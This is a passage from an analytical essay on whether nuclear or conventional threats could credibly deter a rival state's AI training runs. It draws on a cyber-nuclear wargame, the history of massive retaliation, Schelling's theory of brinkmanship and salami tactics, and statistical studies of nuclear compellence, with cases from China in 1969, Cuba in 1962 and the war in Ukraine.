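A wargame comes closer to a real decision because people have to argue with each other before they act. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran one with 580 players in 115 teams of four to six, in places including the Naval War College, Harvard, Norway and Thailand. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour took control of a border region after stirring up an uprising there. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first.

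The teams differed only in their cyber capabilities. Some had a cyberweapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons, at least for a while. Some learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. Others were in both situations, or neither.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|
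| Cyberweapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Cyberweapon and weakness | 38% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

In the game, the weakness mostly made players more cautious, and some explained that they doubted their own weapons would work. Many theorists had expected it to be the dangerous part, because a government that feared losing its nuclear weapons might use them early. The teams with the cyberweapon took more risks. In the second crisis, most of them used it, often alongside plans to destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces with air strikes or other conventional attacks. More than 30 percent of the teams without the cyberweapon still included one in their plans.

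In the notation used earlier, the cyberweapon reduced *K*, the losses a state expects from attacking, because players thought it would prevent retaliation. The game therefore suggests that a nuclear threat over AI would be more credible if A thought it could disarm B first. Without that confidence, players held back even when an enemy had invaded their country and was close to using nuclear weapons. Across all the teams, only 9 percent used nuclear weapons in the second crisis, and one player who pushed to do so reported being "overruled and impeached" by colleagues. Starting a training run is far less provocative than invading a country and coming close to using nuclear weapons.

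The players also disagreed about how serious a cyberattack on nuclear command systems would be. Many who used the cyberweapon called it a less escalatory option, partly because they thought it would be hard to trace. But one team that had the weakness authorized its lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if such an attack succeeded. A and B could easily disagree in a similar way over AI, with A regarding the sabotage of a training run as a mild alternative to bombing and B regarding it as an act of war.

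The game provides limited evidence because the teams planned without a live opponent, and the designers deliberately made the cyberweapon stronger than a real one would probably be. Only 16 percent of the players described themselves as nuclear experts. The groups were also small. Dividing 115 teams into four groups leaves fewer than 30 per group, so the 21 percent in the table represents about six teams at most.

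### A training run has no victims yet

All this research concerns attacks. A cyberattack on a power grid does immediate harm, and both governments can count the deaths even if they disagree about who was responsible. A training run may use a great deal of electricity, but people outside the company may not notice it, and the harm that A fears would come later, if at all.

Under Mallory's method of matching effects, A would therefore have to match its response to a forecast of harm, and the two sides may disagree enormously about that forecast. Suppose that B's gaining a decisive advantage would do 5,000 units of harm to A, and A thinks the run has a 10 percent chance of leading to it. The expected harm to A is then 500, the figure used earlier. If B thinks the chance is one in a thousand, it will put the expected harm at only 5. A bombing that A considered restrained would then seem to B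 about a hundred times too severe, and no evidence could settle the disagreement before the model existed.

The recognised thresholds also put A at a disadvantage. B would cross no established line by starting a training run, whereas A would cross one by bombing B's territory and a much more serious one by using a nuclear weapon. Other states would see A escalating in response to an activity that many of them also carry on, and whose legality A would have to challenge. A could try to establish a new threshold by announcing a limit on the size of training runs, but B would have to accept it as a real dividing line, and it would have no history comparable to the decades of non-use behind the nuclear threshold.

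Public attitudes would probably weaken A's threat further. In Kreps and Schneider's experiment, most people would not support air strikes even after a cyberattack that killed thousands of their fellow citizens, whereas a training run would not have killed anyone. At least one of their possible explanations, the difficulty of identifying who launched a cyberattack, would not apply, because everyone would know who owned a data centre the size of a small town.

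Applying these results to AI requires some caution. A guest on Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026) said that researchers have little data on cyber and nuclear operations together, and that comparisons with Pearl Harbor or 9/11 have drawn attention to worst cases and unlikely scenarios. Researchers have even less data on AI. The stakes may also be far higher than in an ordinary cyberattack, and B would have less reason to dismiss A's threat if B thought A saw its survival at risk.

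### Alliances and the case for linking unlike things

States have often threatened one kind of action to prevent another, and some of those threats appear to have worked. During the Cold War, the United States promised to defend Western Europe against a conventional invasion, with nuclear weapons if necessary. No invasion came, though nobody can prove that the promise prevented it. According to Kreps and Schneider, American officials worried that Moscow would not believe the promise, so they took public steps that would commit the United States to fight. Hundreds of thousands of American troops were stationed in Europe, where an invasion would have killed many of them.

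On a smaller scale, Mallory credits American intervention with deterring Chinese pressure short of war at Scarborough Shoal in the South China Sea and around the Japanese-controlled Senkaku Islands. He calls these successes exceptions, however, and says that dozens of similar incidents went unanswered. *Back to Reality* (2018) examines two cases in which the United States used retaliation outside cyberspace to halt Russian and Chinese cyber operations that had already done harm.

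The Cuban Missile Crisis is closer to the case of AI because the Soviet Union had not attacked anyone. In 1962 it was installing missiles in Cuba, and the United States imposed a naval blockade and threatened further military action until the Soviet leadership agreed to remove them. A state can therefore use force to make a rival give up a capability it has not yet used. But American aircraft had photographed the missiles, which had no peaceful use, and President Kennedy could specify exactly what had to be removed. In return, he pledged not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. To do the same with AI, A would need clear evidence of what B was building, a demand that B could meet without giving up ordinary computing, and probably a concession of its own.

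The promise to Europe would be harder to copy. Soviet leaders knew what would count as an invasion and could avoid a war by leaving the border where it was. A threat over AI would require B to give up something its companies were already building, and A could not station troops in B's data centres to prove it was serious. A could make a joint commitment with its allies, so that it would lose their trust if it backed down. But the allies would have to be willing to go to war over a training run, and they would have the same doubts as B about whether A was willing to do so.

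## Why did massive retaliation lose credibility, and does the lesson apply to AI?

In the 1950s the United States tried to deter many kinds of aggression around the world with one very large threat. President Eisenhower's government adopted this policy, massive retaliation, in 1953 and announced it in January 1954. Within a few years many American strategists had concluded that nobody would believe the threat in the crises most likely to arise.

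### What the policy promised

Eisenhower adopted massive retaliation mainly to save money. Security spending had passed $50 billion a year because of the Korean War and the build-up that followed it, and the government ran a deficit of $9.4 billion in fiscal year 1953. In October 1953 Eisenhower approved NSC 162/2, a secret policy statement in which the National Security Council (1953) argued that the country had to meet the Soviet threat without seriously weakening its own economy. The Council emphasized the ability to inflict "massive retaliatory damage" and wrote, in a sentence it kept from the public, that in a war the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions".

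Secretary of State John Foster Dulles presented massive retaliation in *The Evolution of Foreign Policy* (1954), a speech to the Council on Foreign Relations. He argued that an enemy could choose where and how to attack, so a country that met every attack on the spot would have to be ready to fight in the Arctic and the tropics, with old weapons and new ones. He preferred to rely on a capacity to retaliate "instantly, by means and at places of our choosing". He compared this to a town where people lock their doors but don't post an armed guard in every house, because the police can punish burglars.

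Dulles promised less than people remember. He did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons, he said that local defence would always matter, and he conceded that communists might still win in some places. A few weeks later, according to TIME's *STRATEGY*, he told reporters he had never said that the United States would retaliate instantly, only that it needed the capacity to do so. Other officials gave their own versions. Teaching American History's *Observations on Massive Retaliation*, a March 1954 critique, notes that Eisenhower denied the doctrine was new while Dulles maintained that it was. Some of the vagueness was deliberate, because Dulles wanted the enemy to be unsure when and where the United States would act.

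### Kaufmann's three tests

The political scientist William Kaufmann replied the same year in "The Requirements of Deterrence". *Realistically imagining the unimaginable* (Li, 2018), a history thesis on the Pentagon's civilian strategists, quotes the essay's central passage. To be deterred, the enemy must believe that the threatener can act, that the enemy's losses would then outweigh its gains, and that the threatener "really would act". Kaufmann thought massive retaliation failed all three tests, but his best evidence concerned the last. The United States had just suffered 137,000 casualties in the Korean War without using a nuclear weapon. Soviet leaders had little reason to expect it to use one in the next small war, when the Soviet Union would have more bombs of its own.

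Dulles drew the opposite lesson from Korea. He said the fighting stopped because the communist side faced the possibility that it would spread beyond the limits they had chosen. Washington had hinted at escalation in 1953, but Stalin had also died that March, and both sides were tired of the war, so the armistice doesn't show which of them was right.

In the notation used earlier, state A prefers to attack if *r* × *L* > *K*. Soviet bombers, and later missiles, raised *K* from the losses of a distant war to the possible destruction of American cities. They did not raise *L*, what the United States would lose if a small country or an island changed hands. Before Dulles gave his speech, the National Security Council had already written in NSC 162/2 that as general war became more devastating for both sides, the threat of it would become "less available as a sanction against local aggression".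 In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a 1959 lecture, Ellsberg (1968) argued that threats in general tend to be implausible because punishing usually hurts the threatener too.

General Maxwell Taylor, the Army's chief of staff from 1955 to 1959, argued in his 1960 book *The Uncertain Trumpet* that massive retaliation left a president facing a limited attack with two choices, general nuclear war or retreat. Taylor had a stake in the debate, since Eisenhower had paid for bombers partly by shrinking the Army. But the crises of the 1950s gave his argument some support.

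### Indochina, the Taiwan Strait and Hungary

The first case was Indochina, where the communist-led Viet Minh were fighting to end French rule with weapons and advisers from China. The National Security Council had written that an attack on Indochina "probably would compel" the United States to respond with force, and Dulles had warned that if China's army openly joined the war, the consequences might not be confined to Indochina. China did not send its army, but it kept supplying the Viet Minh, who captured the French base at Dien Bien Phu in May 1954. Eisenhower considered air strikes but would not order them without support from Congress and allies, and Britain refused to take part. That July, a settlement at Geneva left the northern half of Vietnam to the communists.

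A defender of the policy can fairly say that China never committed the act Dulles named. But China did not need to, because its side won half the country by lesser means that his threat did not cover.

The Taiwan Strait is a better case for the defenders. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists, who had lost the Chinese civil war, held Taiwan and some small islands near the mainland, including Quemoy. China began shelling Quemoy in September 1954. Congress authorised Eisenhower to defend Taiwan the following January, and in March he and Dulles said publicly that the United States might use smaller nuclear weapons in a war. China offered talks in April, and the shelling died down. But by then China had captured one group of islands, and the Nationalists had evacuated another.

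China shelled Quemoy heavily again in 1958. American warships escorted supply convoys most of the way to the island, the Nationalists held on, and by October China had reduced its fire. The nuclear threat may have helped, but the convoys and the large garrison also helped, and nobody can separate their effects. Schelling observed that the Chinese never had to admit that American threats had held them back. He also suspected that they enjoyed being able to start a crisis over Quemoy whenever they liked and keep it under control.

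Dulles counted these episodes as successes. In a 1956 interview with Life magazine, he said the United States had kept the peace by going to the brink of war over Korea, Indochina and Taiwan. His critics disagreed, and Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017) credits the Democratic politician Adlai Stevenson with the mocking word "brinkmanship".

In November 1956 Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary, and the United States did not intervene. Dulles had promised to resist communist expansion, but Hungary was already under Soviet control, so this was not exactly a failed threat. Schelling argues that the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to fight, that Hungary did not seem worth the risk, even though the West was not afraid of losing a war.

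An AI project is more like Hungary than Quemoy. The Nationalists already held Quemoy, and China would have had to attack to take it. B's data centres are on B's own territory, where B has forces to protect them, and A would have to start the fighting.

### Flexible response

Dulles himself began to retreat from massive retaliation. In a 1957 article that Schelling quotes, he hoped that by the 1960s countries near the Soviet Union and China could resist a conventional invasion with smaller nuclear weapons, leaving Moscow to decide whether to begin an all-out nuclear war. In its written policy, the government remained willing to use nuclear weapons early. Wellerstein (2020), in *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, quotes the 1956 version, which provided for nuclear weapons in operations "short of general war" if the president authorised them.

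President Kennedy made the larger change after 1961. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, brought in civilian strategists, including Kaufmann, and Kennedy recalled Taylor from retirement as an adviser. They built up conventional forces so that the United States could match its response to the attack, a strategy Taylor had called flexible response. In 1965 the nuclear strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the United States was committed to "meeting local action at the local level, at least initially". NATO adopted its own version in 1967. The nuclear threat remained in reserve for a war that conventional forces were losing.

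A government that wanted to stop a rival's AI project could borrow only part of flexible response. The strategy was believable in Europe because the troops could block an invading army, and a president could order them to fight without risking everything at once. The government has no similar force that can block its rival's next training run. The rival would readily believe a smaller threat, such as an export ban, but a ban is also much easier to live with than a bombing.

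### Commitment and chance

Schelling looked for ways to make large threats believable without assuming that leaders would calmly choose disaster. One was commitment, which often means giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy can't expect it to. The small American garrison in West Berlin, like the American troops elsewhere in Europe, committed the United States in a similar way, because an attack that killed its soldiers would have left Washington almost no way to back down.

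The Berlin commitment held because everyone knew its boundary. The Western powers also claimed a say over the whole city, but that claim was vaguer. When East Germany built the Wall in 1961, they chose to interpret the claim leniently and did not fight. A limit on computing could be interpreted leniently too. Officials in A could decide that B's run was an experiment, or that B had measured its computing differently, and they would be under great pressure to do so if the alternative was war.

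A country threatening force could stake its reputation on a limit to AI development, as Congress did over Taiwan. But Schelling warned that a country can be exceptionally concerned about only so many things, and that a resolution for "every small piece of the world" would weaken them all. Deterring AI development would require many such pledges, because developers can make progress with more chips, better methods or longer training runs, and a limit on one leaves the others unrestricted.

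Schelling's second answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance", the title of a chapter in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A government can threaten to do something dangerous, such as imposing a blockade, that might start a ruinous war through an accident or a misjudgement. It need not claim that it would start the war deliberately. Each side then tests how much of this shared risk the other will bear.

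Although a successful threat is never carried out, its size matters because the threat may fail or the threatened act may happen by mistake. A sensible government therefore uses the smallest threat that will work (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath 2023). Contributors to a roundtable in RJISSF, an online forum on international security, point out that brinkmanship depends on a strong possibility of war that nobody intended, and historians dispute how often such wars occur. McDermott looks for the element of chance in the leaders themselves, who differ in self-control and tolerance for risk, so neither can be sure what the other will do.

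### Ten small steps

Schelling argued that salami tactics are hardest to stop when no sharp difference separates a minor offence from a major one. AI training is a good example because a developer can enlarge a training run by any amount.

Suppose A's red line is still 10²⁸ operations, and B wants a model that needs 10²⁹. B gets there in ten steps, each run about 26 percent larger than the last. A loses 50 units of security with each step, or 500 over all ten. A would lose 300 units in a war, which would certainly stop B's programme where it stood.

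If A considers only the next step, it will never fight, because it would lose 300 in a war to save 50. After ten steps it has lost 500, which is 200 more than it would have lost in the war.

A government that looked further ahead might do better. If A were certain that B would take all ten steps, A would gain by fighting over the first, and B, knowing this, would not begin. Salami tactics work because A is not certain, and B can announce after each step that it has finished. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will take all the remaining steps rather than stop after the present one. Fighting over the first step then saves A an expected 50 + 450 × *p*, which is more than 300 only if *p* is above about 56 percent. The table gives the same calculation for later steps, assuming that A must fight now or never.

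| Step B is about to take | Harm from this step and all later ones | How sure A must be that B will go all the way |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 500 | 56% |
| 2nd | 450 | 63% |
| 3rd | 400 | 71% |
| 4th | 350 | 83% |
| 5th | 300 | Even certainty is not enough |

A learns more about B's intentions with each step B takes, but it also has less left to save. By the time B's aim is obvious, what remains may no longer be worth fighting a war over.

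Schelling's threat of chance can repair this, within limits. Suppose A responds to each step with a blockade that carries some risk of war and lasts until B reverses the step. If A expects the blockade to succeed, it will accept a risk of up to about 17 percent, because it would lose 300 in a war and a successful blockade would save it 50. Suppose the whole project is worth 100 to B, or 10 for each step, and B would lose 400 in a war. B should then give way if the risk is above 2.5 percent, since 2.5 percent of 400 is 10. A blockade with a risk between 2.5 and 17 percent should therefore make B reverse the step while remaining acceptable to A.

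But if B values the project at 1,000, each step is worth 100, and B will tolerate a risk of up to 25 percent. That is more than A will accept, so the blockade fails. If B keeps testing A anyway, the danger accumulates. Over ten crises that each carry a 10 percent risk of war, the chance of at least one war is 65 percent.

### What if survival is at stake?

Defenders of a threat over AI can reply that these numbers don't account for what makes AI different. Kaufmann's critique was about small wars in distant places, and it gave no reason to doubt that the United States would retaliate for a nuclear attack on itself. If a rival's superintelligence could end A's existence as an independent state, A's leaders would be defending something far more valuable than Quemoy. Nearly all of the harm would also come with the step that produced superintelligence, rather than in ten equal portions, so A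 would still have almost everything to save after B had taken the first five steps.

This reply removes the trap in the table, but only if A holds several beliefs at once. Suppose that A would lose 5,000 if B came to dominate it, and that an attack has an even chance of preventing this. If A would lose 300 in the war, as before, it should attack once it thinks the next step is more than 12 percent likely to give B that power. But B has nuclear weapons, and A might lose another 5,000 in a nuclear war. If the attack has a 10 percent chance of leading to one, A's expected loss from attacking rises to 800, and it must think the next step at least 32 percent likely to be decisive. At a 40 percent chance of nuclear war, the threshold is 92 percent. Above a 44 percent chance, A should not attack even if it is certain that the next step would be decisive.

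So the value of survival makes the threat more credible only if A thinks attacking is much safer than waiting. Ordinary nuclear deterrence differs because a government that retaliates after a nuclear attack has already lost much of what restraint could have saved, while a government deciding what to do about a training run still has its cities to lose.

A would also have to hold these beliefs at the right time. Early on, each step is unlikely to be decisive, and waiting for the next one seems to carry little risk. Later the danger is more obvious, but an attack may be less likely to work, because B could have copied the model elsewhere or be using it to improve its defences. The threat is most believable in between, when A thinks superintelligence is close, can still stop it, and does not expect B to retaliate with nuclear weapons. That period might last only months, and A would have to recognise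 it even though a rival's progress is hard to judge from outside.

B's leaders might also think their survival was at stake, especially if they believed that A was building superintelligence too. They would then be less willing to stop, for the same reason that A was willing to attack. In 1953, the National Security Council wrote that fear of general war would not stop Soviet leaders from taking measures they considered necessary against a serious threat to their security.

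Finally, B has to believe that A is afraid. Dulles said in a later speech, reported in TIME, that retaliatory power was useless without the will to use it, and that potential aggressors had to be able to see that will. Any government can easily say that a rival's AI threatens the nation's survival. B would learn more from whether A, before issuing the threat, was paying for precautions that only a frightened government would want, such as protecting its population and dispersing its forces.

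## How often have nuclear threats changed behaviour that was not nuclear?

Critics of massive retaliation relied mostly on logic and a few crises. More recently, political scientists have tried to settle the argument by counting how often nuclear-armed states get what they want. Their answers conflict, partly because they count different things.

### Three counts

The most favourable evidence for nuclear coercion comes from the International Crisis Behavior database, which records who took part in each crisis and how it turned out for them. *Winning with the Bomb* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) used it to study crises from 1945 to 2000, and found that nuclear-armed states were more likely to prevail against non-nuclear opponents and that these crises ended sooner. The advantage shrank or disappeared when both sides had nuclear weapons.

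Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, used the same database but kept only crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. He found that the side with the larger arsenal did better. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter from his later book, reports that superior states were over ten times more likely than inferior ones to achieve their basic goals. He builds on Schelling's idea that a nuclear crisis is a contest in taking risks, and argues that the state with the larger arsenal will accept a greater chance of nuclear war because it would suffer less in one than its opponent.

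*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) reached the opposite conclusion in the same issue of the same journal. It used a different database, which Sechser had built to study compellence in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011). The database contains 210 episodes in which a state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened force. Some demands came from several states at once, so there are 242 pairings of a threatener with a target, and the threatener had nuclear weapons in about 50 of them. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the threatener did not have to use force.

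In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, Sechser and Fuhrmann report that threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded 20 percent of the time and threats by other states 32 percent. When only the threatener had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 percent. Their statistical model, which accounted for conventional strength, past conflict, the stakes and displays of force, predicted success rates of 29 percent with nuclear weapons and 41 percent without. That gap was small enough to be due to chance, so they do not conclude that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. They got similar results when they compared the sizes of arsenals, and when they relaxed the definition of success to allow partial compliance and limited fighting.

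| Study | Cases | Result | Share of cases with a nuclear threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beardsley and Asal | 79 pairings in 36 crises, at least one side nuclear | Nuclear states do better against non-nuclear ones | 6% |
| Kroenig | 52 pairings in 20 crises, both sides nuclear | The larger arsenal does better | 17% |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | 242 pairings in 210 threats | Nuclear states do no better than others | 12% of threats by nuclear states |

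The last column comes from *Compelling with the Bomb?* (Downes and Glaser 2024), a draft of an article published in 2026 as *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*. Downes and Glaser searched the cases in all three studies for actual nuclear threats and found few. The studies are therefore better evidence of the value of owning nuclear weapons than of the value of threatening to use them.

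### Why the studies disagree

*Standoffs* cites an analysis that found no coercive threat in about 85 percent of the observations in the crisis database. In 1964, for example, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to the Congo to rescue hostages, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The database lists this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, and Kroenig's analysis treats it as one nuclear power prevailing over another, although neither had asked the other for anything.

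Kroenig has defended the database as well tested and widely accepted, and he debated his critics in blog posts including *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*. One reason to include crises without explicit threats is that, if every government takes its opponent's nuclear weapons into account, the owner does not need to mention them. Sechser and Fuhrmann tested this idea by including all compellent threats by nuclear states, whether or not the threats were nuclear, and found that nuclear states had no advantage.

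The studies also define success differently. Many researchers count the 1991 Gulf War as a victory for the United States, which drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Sechser and Fuhrmann count it as a failure, because the United States had threatened force to make Iraq leave without a war. Their definition is better for AI, because if state A has to bomb state B's data centres, its threat has failed even if the bombing stops the training run.

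Deterring an action also differs from compelling one. In *Nuclear weapons as shields* (2009), Beardsley and Asal found that the opponents of nuclear-armed states held back from violent aggression. This is consistent with Sechser and Fuhrmann's results, since a weapon can discourage attacks on its owner without helping the owner to change what others do. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that different nuclear crises follow different logics. If so, the results of studies that pool crises will depend on which ones they include.

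The hardest problem is that governments choose which crises to enter. Suppose 100 governments are considering a step that a nuclear-armed state opposes, and 80 of them drop the idea because they fear its weapons. The other 20 go ahead, and threats stop 6 of them. A database of threats would show a success rate of 30 percent, although nuclear weapons had changed the behaviour of 86 governments. The 20 that went ahead were also the most determined or best protected, so a threat that failed against them might have worked against the rest.

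Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for signs that nuclear states make demands that are harder to win, but found the reverse. Territory or who governed a country was the subject of 51 percent of nuclear states' demands, compared with 72 percent of other states' demands. This supports their argument, but we can learn little from it about governments that gave way before anyone threatened them. Downes and Glaser know of no such cases and doubt that there were many. They reason that a government would concede this way only over something important, so historians would probably have noticed, and that the government could usually wait to see whether the threat ever came.

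### Ten threats since 1945

Downes and Glaser took a narrower approach, looking only for cases in which a nuclear-armed state demanded that an adversary change the status quo and threatened, in words or actions, to use a nuclear weapon if it refused. They found only ten such threats since 1945. They left out many famous crises, including those over the Taiwan Strait, because the nuclear threats in them were meant to deter. They also left out Korea in 1953 because they find none of the accounts of how Washington conveyed a nuclear threat to China credible.

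Three of the ten threats succeeded: the American threat to Japan in August 1945, the American threat over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. The failures include Soviet demands that Western troops leave West Berlin and India's demand in 2001–02 that Pakistan stop supporting terrorist groups.

A success rate of 30 percent is close to the rate for all compellent threats in Sechser's database, nuclear or not, which *Standoffs* puts at more than 30 percent. But recoding just one of the ten cases would move the rate by ten points, and scholars disagree about several of them. In 1956 the Soviet Union threatened Britain and France with rockets unless they ended their invasion of Egypt. They did, so Sechser and Fuhrmann count the threat as a success. Downes and Glaser call it a failure because the Soviet Union was bluffing and American economic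 pressure explains the withdrawal. The two pairs also disagree about the 1969 threat against China. Sechser and Fuhrmann's main analysis counts it as a failure because there was some fighting before China complied, although elsewhere in their book they call it "apparently successful".

The relevant precedents for AI are nuclear threats that stopped something other than nuclear activity. The Cuban case is not one, because the Soviet Union was deploying nuclear missiles. Japan's surrender is one, but the United States had already destroyed Hiroshima, Japan had no nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union entered the war against Japan three days after the bombing. The threat to China is therefore the only peacetime success on the list.

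### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a small island in the river between the two countries, and killed about 30 soldiers. A larger clash followed on 15 March. Soviet leaders feared a Chinese invasion and at first threatened nuclear retaliation to deter one. They also wanted China to return to border talks, but China kept ignoring their requests.

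In June, according to Downes and Glaser, the Soviet Union sent nuclear-capable bombers to the Far East, where they practised attacking models of Chinese nuclear facilities. China still refused to talk. In mid-August, Soviet diplomats began asking other governments, including the American one, how they would react to a nuclear strike on those facilities. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, leaked this, which alarmed Mao. Soviet forces also ambushed a Chinese patrol that month and grounded their aircraft in the region, which air forces often do before an attack. China soon agreed to negotiate and dropped its demand that Moscow first admit the existing border rested on "unequal" treaties.

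Downes and Glaser think the evidence is overwhelming that Chinese leaders expected a nuclear attack. The Soviet Union had several advantages that A would probably lack. China's nuclear arsenal was tiny, and Soviet leaders thought they could destroy it in a first strike. They also feared that China's much larger army would overwhelm theirs in a conventional war, which made it more believable that they would use nuclear weapons instead.

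The Soviet Union also demanded very little, only that China talk. Once talks began, China refused to give any ground. The two countries did not settle most of the border until 1991, when the Soviet Union accepted that Zhenbao was Chinese.

### Nixon's secret alert

In October of the same year, President Nixon tried to use a nuclear alert to end the Vietnam War. He had written privately to the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, that without a breakthrough by 1 November he would turn to "measures of great consequence and force". When Ho rejected this ultimatum, Nixon ordered the alert, hoping it would frighten the Soviet Union into pressing North Vietnam to settle.

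The alert ran from 13 to 30 October. The Air Force stopped some training flights, put more bombers on alert and flew armed B-52s over the polar ice. Nixon wanted Soviet intelligence to notice but did not want the American public to find out, so the measures were too limited to be convincing. Nobody told Moscow clearly that the alert was about Vietnam, and Soviet leaders, who were in a dispute with China, could have taken it for a warning about that. The United States did not sign a peace agreement until January 1973.

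Downes and Glaser think the case provides almost no evidence about whether a well-made threat would work. It does show how easily a government can fail to connect a threat to a demand. If A put its missiles on alert because it had secret evidence about a training run, B's generals might see the alert without knowing about the run. B's leaders could connect the two only if A told them, and A might hesitate for fear of exposing its source.

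In August 1969, by contrast, Moscow asked foreign governments about one particular attack, and China already knew what Moscow wanted it to do.

### Russia and Western arms for Ukraine

The most extensive recent record of nuclear threats comes from Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* describes Russia's threats as implicit and intended to coerce Ukraine and deter the West. On the first day of the invasion, President Putin warned outsiders that interference would bring consequences they had never seen. Three days later, he raised the readiness of his nuclear forces.

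Liviu Horovitz and Michal Smetana have compiled a chronology of nuclear statements and actions by both sides, *Russia's Nuclear Signaling in the War Against Ukraine* (2026). Most of the Russian signals were warnings that events might run out of control rather than explicit threats, according to a summary of the project, Peace Research Center Prague's *Chronological tracing of nuclear signalling between Russia and NATO during Ukraine war* (2025). These warnings were much like Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. Western governments mostly avoided making nuclear threats and focused on warning Russia not to use nuclear weapons. Horovitz and Smetana conclude that Russia's signals influenced Western decisions, but that the West's careful management of escalation limited what Russia could gain from them.

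NATO countries did not send troops to fight in Ukraine or shoot down Russian aircraft there. Russia's nuclear arsenal was surely one reason, but Putin's threats may have added little. President Biden already knew that fighting Russia could lead to nuclear war, and he had said in December 2021, before the invasion, that he did not intend to send American troops.

The effect on weapons deliveries is easier to see. The United States sent Ukraine HIMARS rocket launchers in June 2022, but only after Ukraine promised not to fire the rockets into Russia, and it withheld the longest-range missiles. In January 2023 it agreed to send tanks, but Biden refused to provide F-16 fighters. He agreed in May to let allies train Ukrainian pilots, and the first F-16s arrived in the summer of 2024. Ukraine first used American ATACMS missiles in October 2023, but Biden did not let it fire them deep into Russia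 until November 2024.

Delays of one or two years matter in a war, and fear of escalation caused some of them. But officials also cited reasons such as small stocks, training time and the difficulty of maintaining the equipment. They also worried about conventional Russian attacks on NATO territory. Nobody can say how many months of delay the nuclear threats alone caused.

The threats did not stop the weapons from arriving, and Russia's revision of its nuclear doctrine in November 2024 did not reverse Biden's decision on ATACMS. The threats also did not stop Ukraine from fighting for land that Russia claimed. Putin announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions in September 2022 and promised to defend them by every available means. Within six weeks Russia had to withdraw from Kherson, the only regional capital its army had captured since the invasion. American officials had feared that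 Russia might use a nuclear weapon to avoid a rout there, but it did not. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), an essay prompted partly by Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bomber bases, argues that states and armed groups have become more willing to strike nuclear powers with conventional weapons.

Ukraine's supporters were, in effect, using salami tactics against a nuclear power. They sent somewhat more powerful weapons, waited to see what Russia did, and then sent others. Each time Russia did not carry out a threat, its next one became less convincing. Suppose, for example, that B thinks there is a 50 percent chance that A is serious, and that a serious A would have a 20 percent chance of attacking each time B crosses its red line. B's initial estimate of *q*, the chance that A carries out its threat, is then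 10 percent. If B crosses the line five times and A does not attack, B should lower its belief that A is serious to about 25 percent, and its estimate of *q* to about 5 percent.

This reasoning holds only if the steps are alike. None of the deliveries threatened the survival of the Russian state, so Russia's restraint is weak evidence of what it would have done if one had. In *How to Assess Nuclear Threats in the Twenty-First Century* (2026), George Perkovich warns against the opposite error of talking about nuclear danger so loosely that a manipulative government can create more fear.

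### A demand to stop an AI project

Downes and Glaser expect a nuclear threat to be more credible when the threatener has a great deal at stake, cares more about the issue than the target does, has a real nuclear advantage and cannot easily get what it wants by conventional means. The successful cases suggest that what the threatener demands also matters. The table compares the two peacetime successes with the case of A and B.

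| | China, 1969 | Cuba, 1962 | A's demand to B over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the target had to do | Attend border talks | Remove missiles | Stop developing its most advanced models |
| What it lost | Very little | A new military advantage | Possibly its economic and military future |
| How it could save face | It conceded nothing in the talks | An American promise not to invade, and a secret missile trade | Call the halt a technical delay |
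| Nuclear balance | The Soviet Union expected to win with a first strike | The United States was far ahead but still vulnerable | Both can retaliate |

If A believed that B's project threatened A's survival, A would have more at stake than almost any state that has made a nuclear threat. Sechser and Fuhrmann found no case among the failed threats they studied in which the survival of the threatening state, or even of its government, was in danger. They accept that nuclear threats might work when the stakes are exceptionally high. So the low success rate of past threats does not prove that A's would fail.

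But B would also have a great deal at stake. Downes and Glaser argue that when each side can destroy the other, only having more at stake can give one side an advantage. If both A and B think superintelligence will decide whether they survive, neither has that advantage. The outcome would then depend on which was willing to take more dangerous steps during the crisis. In 1962 the United States blockaded Cuba, prepared to invade and put its nuclear bombers on alert. News of the highest alert reached Moscow too late to affect Khrushchev's decision to withdraw his missiles. He gave way because he expected an invasion and thought it would lead to nuclear war.

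Some of Sechser and Fuhrmann's objections to nuclear threats do not fit AI well. They stress that a nuclear weapon is useless for seizing territory or freeing hostages, but A would only want to disable B's data centres, not capture them. However, B would expect A to use conventional missiles first, since they would do far less political damage. A nuclear threat would make military sense only against B's whole AI effort, and B would almost certainly retaliate for an attack that large.

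Saving face might be easier for B than it was for Khrushchev, because a company can postpone a training run and blame faulty chips, and the public would never know that its government had given in. But A could not easily tell a real pause from a concealed run. If A insisted on inspectors, the concession would become visible, and B would lose the cover story that made it bearable.

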